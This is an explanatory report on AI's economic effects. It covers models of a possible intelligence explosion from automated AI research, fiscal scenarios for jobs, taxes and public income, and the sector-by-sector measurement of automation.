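Slow growth would not make AI safe. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring some of its dangers sooner. Large gains require machines to take over nearly every task, whereas someone who wants to cause harm may need to disrupt only one. An AI that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at everything else might add little to output and still let a criminal hack the financial system.

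### When AI does the research

Research is also made up of tasks. In Aghion and colleagues' model, if automation stops after some research tasks, research gets a one-time boost, and under the usual assumptions growth eventually returns to its old rate. If machines take over all research tasks, growth can accelerate without limit. Aghion and colleagues also show that at σ = 1, growth can explode with only half the tasks in both production and research automated, for some plausible-looking values of the other parameters. Philip Trammell later found an error in the published proof and supplied a correct one.

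AI research may be the first field in which machines take over nearly all tasks, because most of the work is digital and has clear measures of success. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen next. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In the paper's calculation, only better software can speed up progress, because new chips take years to design and manufacture.

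Let A be the level of software, for example how much a developer can get out of a fixed number of chips. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here E is research effort, λ is how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

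growth rate = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. People often write the same condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three subfields of AI, which give an exponent of 0.39. Every time software doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start from a recent estimate that software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. The table compares this with a case in which the two forces balance and one in which ideas get harder to find too quickly.

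| λ and β | Length of each doubling | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 24% shorter than the last | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | The same | 3.4 years | Unchanged |
| 0.80 and 1.00 | 15% longer than the last | 6.3 years | 29% of the starting pace |

In all three cases, nine doublings make software 512 times as good. Even in the bottom row, where there is no intelligence explosion, the nine doublings take just over six years. Institutions that had trouble adapting to the progress of the early 2020s could also struggle with that pace.

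In the top row, the model goes to infinity less than two months after the ninth doubling, so it can't be right for much longer than the period in the table. The calculation also starts only when AI does all of the research, which has not happened. On the other hand, it assumes today's pace at the start and leaves out any jump when full automation arrives. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could already run the equivalent of at least two million if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems.

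### How good the estimate is

The values of λ and β come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each subfield. This method could leave out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas mattered, or include people who contributed little. The estimates also come from years when developers were rapidly buying more chips. The transformer, for instance, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones, so some of what looks like better software may come from more compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would be lower than the historical figures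 suggest.

Estimates of r may also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Better AI might also have abilities that no number of weaker researchers could match, since a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find what a single very good one does.

It isn't clear what A should measure, because better software can let a developer run more copies of the same model or train a more capable one, and nobody knows how to convert one gain into the other. Genewein and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about compute. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady progress in what AI can do. A tenfold increase in the pace of software progress may therefore produce much less than a tenfold increase in the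 pace of new abilities.

On these estimates, an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility but not the expected result. Chan and colleagues say much the same, although a reader who remembered only the 17-month figure would think an explosion more likely than that.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

The equation leaves out every input to AI research except the researchers themselves. Compute is probably the most important of these, because developers must test most ideas by training models. The weak-link formula shows how much a fixed supply of compute could limit research. Suppose that compute for experiments makes up half the cost of AI research, that it combines with labour as in the harmonic mean, and that its supply can't grow. Even unlimited free researchers would then only double effective research effort.

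Better software could reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this helps only if small experiments remain informative. A threefold gain in efficiency might also make the largest models three times as big in effective terms. If researchers must then test ideas at a constant fraction of that size, their experiments also grow threefold, and the gain cancels out. Under this assumption, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Compute matters much less if researchers can learn what they need from small models, and some results do carry over from very small scales. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

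Training time is another limit, because a large training run can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, so after about eight months software would be doubling faster than a developer could train a new model from scratch. The acceleration could continue only if developers kept improving models they had already trained, or if training became much quicker. Both may be possible, but nobody has shown to what extent.

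Data could also run short, since internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but fewer answers in biology can be checked quickly. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce systems that are far better at AI research and mathematics than at running a hospital.

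Some parts of research may also be hard to automate. A July 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, which Chan and colleagues cite, finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. No one has good data on which tasks would be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

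*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a network of influences. For example, better AI makes researchers more productive, and more research makes AI better. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Whether AI progress accelerates on its own depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

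Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and each extra 1% of research output makes the next AI 1.2% better. The original improvement then leads to a further improvement of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6%. The next round adds 0.36%, and all the improvements, including the original 1%, add up to 2.5%. Progress then stops unless something outside the loop changes, such as the number of chips or people. If the two effects multiplied to more than 1, each round would be larger than the last.

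Cunningham and colleagues estimate, using a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they say that the newest systems are probably approaching that threshold. AI companies' own figures for how much research they automate have risen fast in 2026, but they measure only one part of the loop. A company could hand nearly all its programming to AI while its researchers still spent most of their time waiting for experiments.

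*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. The threshold depends on how research is organised, including how long each development cycle lasts and how much of an improvement carries over into the next system, so it need not match any particular level of capability. A developer could cross the threshold before anyone saw progress speed up. Progress could also be very fast below the threshold if most of it came from spending on chips.

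This complicates plans that rely on a capability cap. Two systems with the same test scores could be on opposite sides of the threshold if one developer uses its system to run the whole research process and the other uses its system only to write code. Inspectors would need to know how developers use their best models as well as how capable those models are.

### From the laboratory to the economy

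An intelligence explosion in AI research would not automatically extend to work on farms, in hospitals or on building sites. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities because AI could become much better at tests of AI research without getting better at most paid work.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expresses more confidence that a change in research would spread. It argues that the amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do, so total research effort will grow far faster once AI's contribution rivals that of people. This change could look sudden. If AI did the equivalent of 1% of human research and grew tenfold a year while human research grew by 5%, total effort would rise by about 14% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. The paper predicts that the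 faster growth in research effort will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

This calculation adds human and AI research together as though either could do all of the other's work. In a weak-link model, a large amount of AI research on the easy parts of a problem would not advance the hard parts. The paper accepts that progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, such as drug development. It argues that enough other fields would speed up to make the overall change enormous. That is possible, but weak-link economists dispute it.

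Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the two kinds of model in GATE (2025). In GATE, investment in chips and software provides more effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The extra output then funds more investment. Tasks are still complements, so those not yet automated limit output. But the user chooses how much effective compute full automation would require, and so must assume an answer to one of the most disputed questions. Jones and Tonetti count Epoch's work among the research that highlights the possibility of explosive growth. GATE is much more useful for finding which assumptions make growth explosive than for predicting when that would happen.

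### Why the forecasts differ by decades

Chan and colleagues mention a tentative extrapolation in which, by mid-2028, AI can complete AI research projects that last several months. The AI Futures Project gives a range of one to ten years for smarter-than-human systems. Between February 2025 and July 2026, a period of rapid progress, the community forecast for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later, from mid-2030 to October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

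Much of the spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. The 2028 extrapolation concerns one kind of work that AI companies understand unusually well and have strong reasons to automate. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. Under this weak-link definition of AGI, the date depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. AI could do the work of programmers, accountants and most lawyers by 2035 and still not meet the definition until 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so 2050 may be late even under this definition.

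Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone were predicting the date of the same event. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by then, somewhat above the nearly 10% in the March draft. An economy doubles in under three years at 30% annual growth, in about seven at 10%, and in 35 at the historical 2%. The blogger found much of the talk sensible but disagrees with Jones about how far growth will be constrained, and thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

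Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the gap to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. The two groups also draw on different periods. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to seven decades of automation across the whole economy, nearly all of it by machines that could each do only a few tasks. People who expect an explosion extrapolate from about a decade of AI progress, most of it driven by chip spending, which can't keep growing at the same rate forever. Neither period includes a time when machines did most of the research.

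The weak-link model seems the better guide to growth in the whole economy over the next ten years or so, because offices, power grids and building sites contain many tasks that better software can't speed up much. AI companies have fewer such tasks, so the feedback model is more relevant there. Both models could easily be right at the same time, with AI systems improving several times faster each year while economic growth stayed near 2%.

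Better data could narrow the disagreement about AI research fairly quickly. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, researchers could estimate r for the companies that matter instead of inferring it from published papers. A developer could also test whether ideas that work in small experiments still work in large ones. If they mostly don't, a software-only explosion becomes much less likely, and control over chips gives governments more control over the pace.

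## Economic scenarios for jobs, taxes and public income

Governments raise much of their revenue from wages and base many benefits on people's work records, so it matters who receives the extra income from a bigger economy. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of machines, a country could get richer while its pension system ran short of contributions. Economists have begun to estimate the size of this problem, and their results vary mainly with how fast automation spreads and who receives the gains.

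### What depends on wages

Most of the research is about the United States. Payroll taxes there pay for most of Social Security, the public pension, and part of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. Unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Many people of working age get health insurance through an employer. Someone who lost a job to AI and stayed out of work for years would lose their wage and often their health insurance, and would later get a smaller pension because Social Security calculates benefits from past earnings.

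These institutions can cope with a slow decline in an occupation. Older workers retire, younger ones train for something else, and few people need help at any one time. If demand collapses within two or three years, contributions fall just as claims rise. Many people also need new skills at once, and 26 weeks is often too short to acquire them.

### Faster growth over thirty years

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, calculate how AI could change American federal debt if Congress did not respond. They start from official projections, in which debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Each of their four scenarios adds further effects of AI to that baseline. They don't estimate how likely each scenario is.

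| Scenario | Output after 30 years | Jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 16% higher | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal growth | 16% higher | No change | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 16% higher | 2% fewer workers | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Capital wins | 35% higher | 6% fewer workers | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

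Under shared growth, debt is 39 percentage points lower than in the baseline, but 30 of those points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, for example, raises existing retirees' benefits only in line with prices, so faster growth leaves them further behind workers. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2 points. For several decades, Congress has kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable relative to GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

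In the last scenario, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the others, but debt ends up no lower than in the previous two because the government collects only about 15% of the new capital income. Dynan and colleagues get this figure by averaging a 10% rate on ordinary new investment with a 28% rate on existing assets and unusually high profits, then lowering the result to allow for evasion. If the same rich households received part of the gains as wages, and so paid their usual average tax rate of 25.9%, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

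The 15% is a rough estimate. It leaves out the risk that rich households save most of their gains, causing demand to fall short of what the economy can produce.

### A similar gain in under four years

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model a gain of similar size by 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. They divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62% of the American workforce, and AI can take over some of their tasks. It doesn't directly affect the work of everyone else, such as builders and electricians. People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in the other group, and unemployment rises if they can't find it quickly. As in weak-link models, the tasks AI can't do limit total output.

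| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
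| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, output is nearly a third higher but total wages barely change. Pay outside cognitive work is 34% higher than it would have been without AI, because labour there has become scarce. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would cover their loss and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. No government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

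Dynan and colleagues' last scenario reaches about the same output gain and labour share as the three-and-a-half-year scenario, but takes thirty years. That would give Congress time to change tax rates several times and correct its mistakes, whereas in three and a half years it might pass one major law.

Less capable AI could strain public finances more. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, while investment is slow to respond. GDP is 7.2% higher, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain.

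Both this use of scenarios and the role of investment go back to Korinek's earlier work. In 2023 he compared three scenarios, one without AGI, one in which it arrived within twenty years and one in which it arrived within five. A 2024 paper with Donghyun Suh described wages as the result of a race between automation, which makes workers easier to replace, and the accumulation of capital, which makes the remaining workers more productive. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse. Wages also depend on investment in the 2026 model. In its extreme scenario, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI if firms find it hard to add capital, and 30% higher if they can add as much as they like at the usual rate of return.

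Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030, largely because their model leaves out robots. It also leaves out slumps in demand and some of the feedback between AI and research. Without that feedback, it can't produce an intelligence explosion. They think nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios, which hardly differ before 2027. When they ran the model on the expectations of American adults, the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Politicians can use that result to see what voters expect, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

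### A simple budget

Suppose a country's total income is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%, so it collects

0.25 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 15 + 6 = 21.

Labour's share then falls to 45%, as in the extreme scenario. The table shows revenue with and without that scenario's economic growth, at three capital tax rates.

| | Wages | Capital income | Revenue with no tax on capital | Revenue at 15% | Revenue at 25% |
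|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 25.0 |
| Labour's share falls, no growth | 45 | 55 | 11.3 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Labour's share falls, 32% growth | 59.4 | 72.6 | 14.9 | 25.7 | 33.0 |

The "no tax on capital" column also applies to a pension scheme that relies on payroll contributions. Even when the economy grows by 32%, the scheme collects slightly less than before.

With capital taxed at 15%, growth raises revenue from 21 to 25.7, but lowers it as a share of total income from 21% to 19.5%. The government can buy more than before if prices stay the same, but it may still struggle because it has to compete with a richer private sector for teachers and nurses. It would have to raise the tax on capital to about 18% to bring revenue back to 21% of income, and to about 34% to pay for a transfer of 9% of GDP as well.

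These rates are probably too low, because the example ignores how owners would respond. Higher taxes on capital discourage investment and drive some of it abroad unless other countries raise theirs too. Workers would also lose some income, since wages tend to be higher when firms can add capital easily. A government could limit the damage by taxing what owners spend, with an exemption for moderate consumption. Dynan and colleagues think such a tax might appeal to governments that act after owners have made large profits but before they have spent them.

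### An economy that doubles every year

In *AI 2040*, wages provide almost no public income. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs.

Governments in the scenario limit the number of robots and AI chips and raise money by auctioning permits to add more. A firm will bid up to the profit it expects from one more robot, so if robots are scarce, most of that profit goes to the government. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that the chip permits are expected to capture a large share of the surplus from AI. The limits quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical review, let production grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million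 robots, and each permit costs about $200,000.

Most of the proceeds go to American adults as a citizens' dividend. The dividend starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, according to the investing site Webull. The United States also pays an average of $1,200 a year to adults in other countries, except China, which has its own boom. That is less than 3% of even the first American dividend, and it may not satisfy the countries whose cooperation the deal needs.

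The 2032 figures are roughly consistent. If the stock of American robots quadrupled to 80 million that year, firms would buy 60 million permits for $12 trillion. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost about the same, and the chip permits would bring in additional revenue. The later figures are harder to reconcile, because the dividend grows 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while output could grow at most eightfold at one doubling a year. Unless inflation explains some of the increase, the dividend's share of national income would have to nearly triple.

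Permits let governments control the pace of automation and raise money to pay people. But if firms pay once for each new machine, a pause in expansion would also stop the revenue. A president who wanted to halt expansion for safety reasons in 2037 might have to cut the income of nearly every voter. An annual fee on machines already in use would avoid this, though it would raise less in the early years.

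### Whether such growth is credible

Conventional forecasts are far lower. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two from 2023 in which AI adds 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model that infers AI companies' expectations from their investment. Average growth in that model rises from 2% to 7%, even with two additional productivity booms.

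In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several economists doubt that a developed country could sustain even double-digit growth, noting that none ever has. Some also expect that shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres, will limit growth. The review of Plan A adds that the plan's limit on robots should itself slow the economy significantly, and that permits would probably cost more than $200,000 if the plan's other assumptions were right.

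The AI Futures Project offers Plan A's effects as predictions, so calling it a governance plan, as Buteau does in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, doesn't answer this objection. A better defence is that AI and robots would replace nearly all human labour, which no earlier technology could do, and that governments in the story hold growth below what would otherwise be possible. The economist Restrepo reaches a similar result in theory. Once machines can do all the work that growth depends on, the economy grows by adding compute, and labour's share of income tends towards zero. His result is about the long run and doesn't imply a date.

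The lack of a precedent is a fairly weak objection, because no earlier economy could manufacture its workers. The timing is much harder to defend. If the number of robots quadrupled every year to reach 80 million in 2032, the United States would need 5 million by 2030, along with the factories and power lines to support them. If the economy grew by 10% a year, governments could still auction permits, but they could not pay anyone a million dollars.

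### Wage insurance and retraining

Many less dramatic reforms would help people move to new jobs. Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and has to accept a lower-paid one. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A worker whose annual pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would have received $10,000 a year. Payments began only when the worker took a new job, which encouraged people to find work. Dynan and colleagues cite research in which eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. The programme has lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim.

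A version for AI would have to address the cause of job loss, since an office worker may have lost a job to AI, a rival firm or both. Dynan and colleagues suggest covering people who lose jobs to large structural changes of any kind, using mass layoffs or falling employment in an occupation as evidence.

The American record on retraining is mixed. Programmes do better when they screen applicants and teach skills that local employers need. Both policies depend on workers having jobs to move to. They fit the modest and substantial scenarios well, but they would do little in an economy where 8% of people work.

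### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s plan for an AGI world* describes it as a call for a new social contract. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI proposes AI driven economic change including robot taxes, public wealth funds* (2026) lists the plan's main economic ideas as creating a public wealth fund, shifting taxes from wages to capital and automated work, and introducing a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

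The fund would own shares in AI companies and related industries and distribute part of the profits to citizens, much as Alaska does with oil money. It would have to be very large to replace wages. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need about $6.75 trillion to give 270 million adults $1,000 a year each. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion annually, which is nearly all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. At the same payout rate, a fund would need at least $125 trillion to pay for it.

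Public ownership has some advantages over a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling off a national fund would meet more political and legal resistance. Companies also avoid taxes partly to pay their shareholders more, and as a shareholder the public would receive a share of that money.

Most of the objections are about how to set up and run the fund. If the government borrowed to buy shares, it would be betting public money on the stock market. If it made AI companies hand over shares instead, it would have to define an AI company, which gets harder as every firm adopts AI. Officials might also use the fund to favour friends or pet projects. The fund also poses a problem for a managed transition, because a government whose dividend depended on OpenAI's profits would have a financial reason not to slow OpenAI down.

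A tax on automated work, often called a robot tax, is similarly hard to define. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend a token tax, a surcharge that customers pay based on how many tokens, or small pieces of text, an AI model processes for them. A country could tax AI use within its borders even if the data centre was abroad, and could enforce the tax with existing systems for governing compute. But a flat charge would tax a hospital's routine paperwork at the same rate as a bank's most profitable trades. A firm that ran its own model might not buy tokens from anyone.

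A shorter work week is attractive but expensive to introduce early. If people work 32 hours instead of 40, output per hour has to rise by 25% to keep weekly output the same, which takes about 11 years at 2% productivity growth. If a law required the change sooner at the same weekly pay, each hour of work would cost employers 25% more, giving them another reason to automate. Shorter hours make more sense when jobs are permanently scarce, but they free up work only for people who can do it. An unemployed accountant couldn't fill the hours a surgeon gives up.

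OpenAI also wants large-scale investment in computing infrastructure, power grids and chip supply, which would benefit it directly. The fund and the new taxes would probably cost it money, so its lobbying will be a better guide to its priorities than the list of proposals.

### Choosing policies before the outcome is clear

Several groups are looking for policies that would be useful in more than one future. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judge eleven policies partly by how well they would hold up in different scenarios. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports on a July 2026 workshop where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations compared two very different futures and looked for steps worth taking in either.

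Wage insurance and a better-run unemployment system are the easiest policies to justify without knowing how AI will develop, because trade and older technologies will keep putting people out of work regardless. A small public wealth fund is also reasonable. Its losses would be limited if AI's economic gains were small, and the government could expand it faster than it could create a new one. A moderate increase in capital taxes is riskier, because it would discourage some investment in every scenario, but if labour's share of income stayed near 59%, the government would have very little lost revenue to replace.

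A basic income large enough to live on makes sense only if jobs become permanently scarce. With unemployment at 3.9%, it would require an enormous tax increase to solve a problem most people didn't have. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models when profits from AI could fund a basic income, on the pessimistic assumption that automation creates no new jobs. Until then, ordinary taxes would have to fund it. Earlier retirement also suits only the extreme scenarios, because in milder ones it would take useful workers out of the economy and add to pension costs. In a mild scenario, permit auctions would also do harm if the limit on machines was tight, and would raise almost no money if it was loose.

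Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass some laws now that would take effect automatically if, for instance, unemployment stayed above a set level or capital's share of income passed a threshold. This would save time, but the threshold for capital's share is hard to choose. In the substantial scenario, labour's share falls in four years by nearly as much as it did in the four decades after 1980, so the speed of the change may be a better trigger than the level.

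Such a trigger would work better for wage insurance than for the wealth fund. By the time capital's share of income had clearly risen, stock prices would already reflect the higher profits, and shareholders would have more money to fight the law.

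## Measuring automation sector by sector

If a law takes effect once automation passes a threshold, someone has to measure automation, and the same is true of most of the trigger points that planners propose. If AI spread through the economy one sector at a time, governments could do much of the measuring with the regulators, surveys and payroll records they already have. They would learn of changes much earlier in some sectors than in others. American regulators hear about a serious robotaxi crash within days, but companies don't have to tell them how much of their software AI writes.

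### Why slow adoption leaves records

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for gradual and visible change. They argue that inventing an AI method, building products with it and changing how people work each have their own speed limit. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, however fast AI methods improve.

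Safety is one limit on how fast a sector can automate. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced data for better software. This took more than two decades because they could expand each round only as far as was safe. In offices, the obstacle is often unwritten knowledge. An AI system can learn how an insurer handles claims only from that insurer, and privacy rules may stop it from applying the lessons elsewhere.

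The steps that slow adoption also create records. A hospital that wants AI to read scans without a radiologist needs an approved device, a contract and an insurer willing to cover mistakes. A warehouse that replaces its pickers has to buy robots and find the electricity to run them. If someone gets hurt, a court can demand the logs. Regulators of medicine, aviation and banking can already inspect the firms they oversee, so a government would not need a new AI agency to track automation in those sectors.

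*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the text of a July lecture to AI researchers, argues that automation also depends on reliability. If an AI agent with a 70% success rate completes the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can safely hand those tasks over, but if it fails unpredictably on any task, the firm can hand over very little that matters. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. He concludes that, for now, no agent can be general-purpose, fully automated and fit for high-stakes work at once. If he is right, regulators have some time in the sectors where mistakes are most dangerous.

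In a November post, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They are among the strongest proponents of gradual change, but they don't think anyone is measuring it well enough. The post announces a new research organisation and lists the speed of diffusion and the prospects of self-improving AI among the subjects on which society needs evidence.

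### Where the records run out

Unlike a new loom, which changed one industry, a new language model reaches lawyers, programmers and insurers on the same day. They often get it through software they already pay for, so there may be no new purchase or permit to count.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a technology can be available without being widely used. In the United States, 40% of adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and these figures don't measure how many hours people spend using either. Measured by hours, AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers did.

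This is a good answer for a firm adopting AI for the first time. It is weaker for a firm that has already reorganised its work around AI agents, because replacing their underlying model with a much better one might take an afternoon. No update could make every electric motor in a factory ten times as capable. Slow adoption in the 2020s could therefore make sudden change possible later, and records of the first adoption would not help anyone predict it.

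Official statistics also lag, and they are imprecise for small groups of workers. Suppose a monthly household survey covers 50,000 workers, roughly the size of the main American one. If 1% of them develop software and a tenth of those are under 26, the survey includes 50 young developers. A 19% fall in their employment would lower that count by about ten, but chance alone often moves a count of 50 by seven or more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes much more detailed figures on occupations, but it combines several years of surveys to produce them, which smooths out any sudden fall.

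Workers don't always tell their employers when they use AI. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 47 countries, and 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. A manager who fills in a government form about the firm's use of AI can report only the use that staff admit to.

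The most serious objection concerns AI research, which may be the first field that companies fully automate. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and they face almost none of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. The users are experts on the product, no customers are involved who could sue, and no sector regulator asks questions. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators the companies should report.

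Narayanan accepts that his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as self-improving AI, but he doesn't expect that to put everyone out of work suddenly. He argues that AI is still much better at tasks with checkable answers than at creative ones, and that a system that improved itself in a laboratory would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. This argument is reasonable for medicine and employment, but it is less reassuring for a government that wants to know about a dangerous system before its developer finishes building it.

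Slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. A criminal can use a new AI capability without reorganising a company first. Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen defences across society instead of restricting who can have the technology. Employment and adoption figures would help very little with this, because an attack could come from a group too small to appear in them.

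### How many firms use AI, and for what

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses about their use of AI and updates the survey every two weeks. In late 2025 it broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in *any* business function. The share of firms reporting AI use then jumped from about a tenth to nearly a fifth, which could be mistaken for a sudden surge in adoption. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026.

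If the share of American firms that report using AI rises by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the pace, but the Bureau learns very little from the answers about how much each firm uses AI. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts the same as a bank that has automated its call centres. A firm that already reports using AI would also give the same answer after replacing half its office staff with it.

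The Anthropic Economic Index tracks which work tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic takes samples of about a million conversations with its Claude models, uses software to sort them by the work task they resemble, and matches the tasks to a government list of what each occupation involves. In the first edition, in February 2025, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. In the January 2026 edition the figure was 49%, but the increase is partly due to having more data, because the later figure combines several samples.

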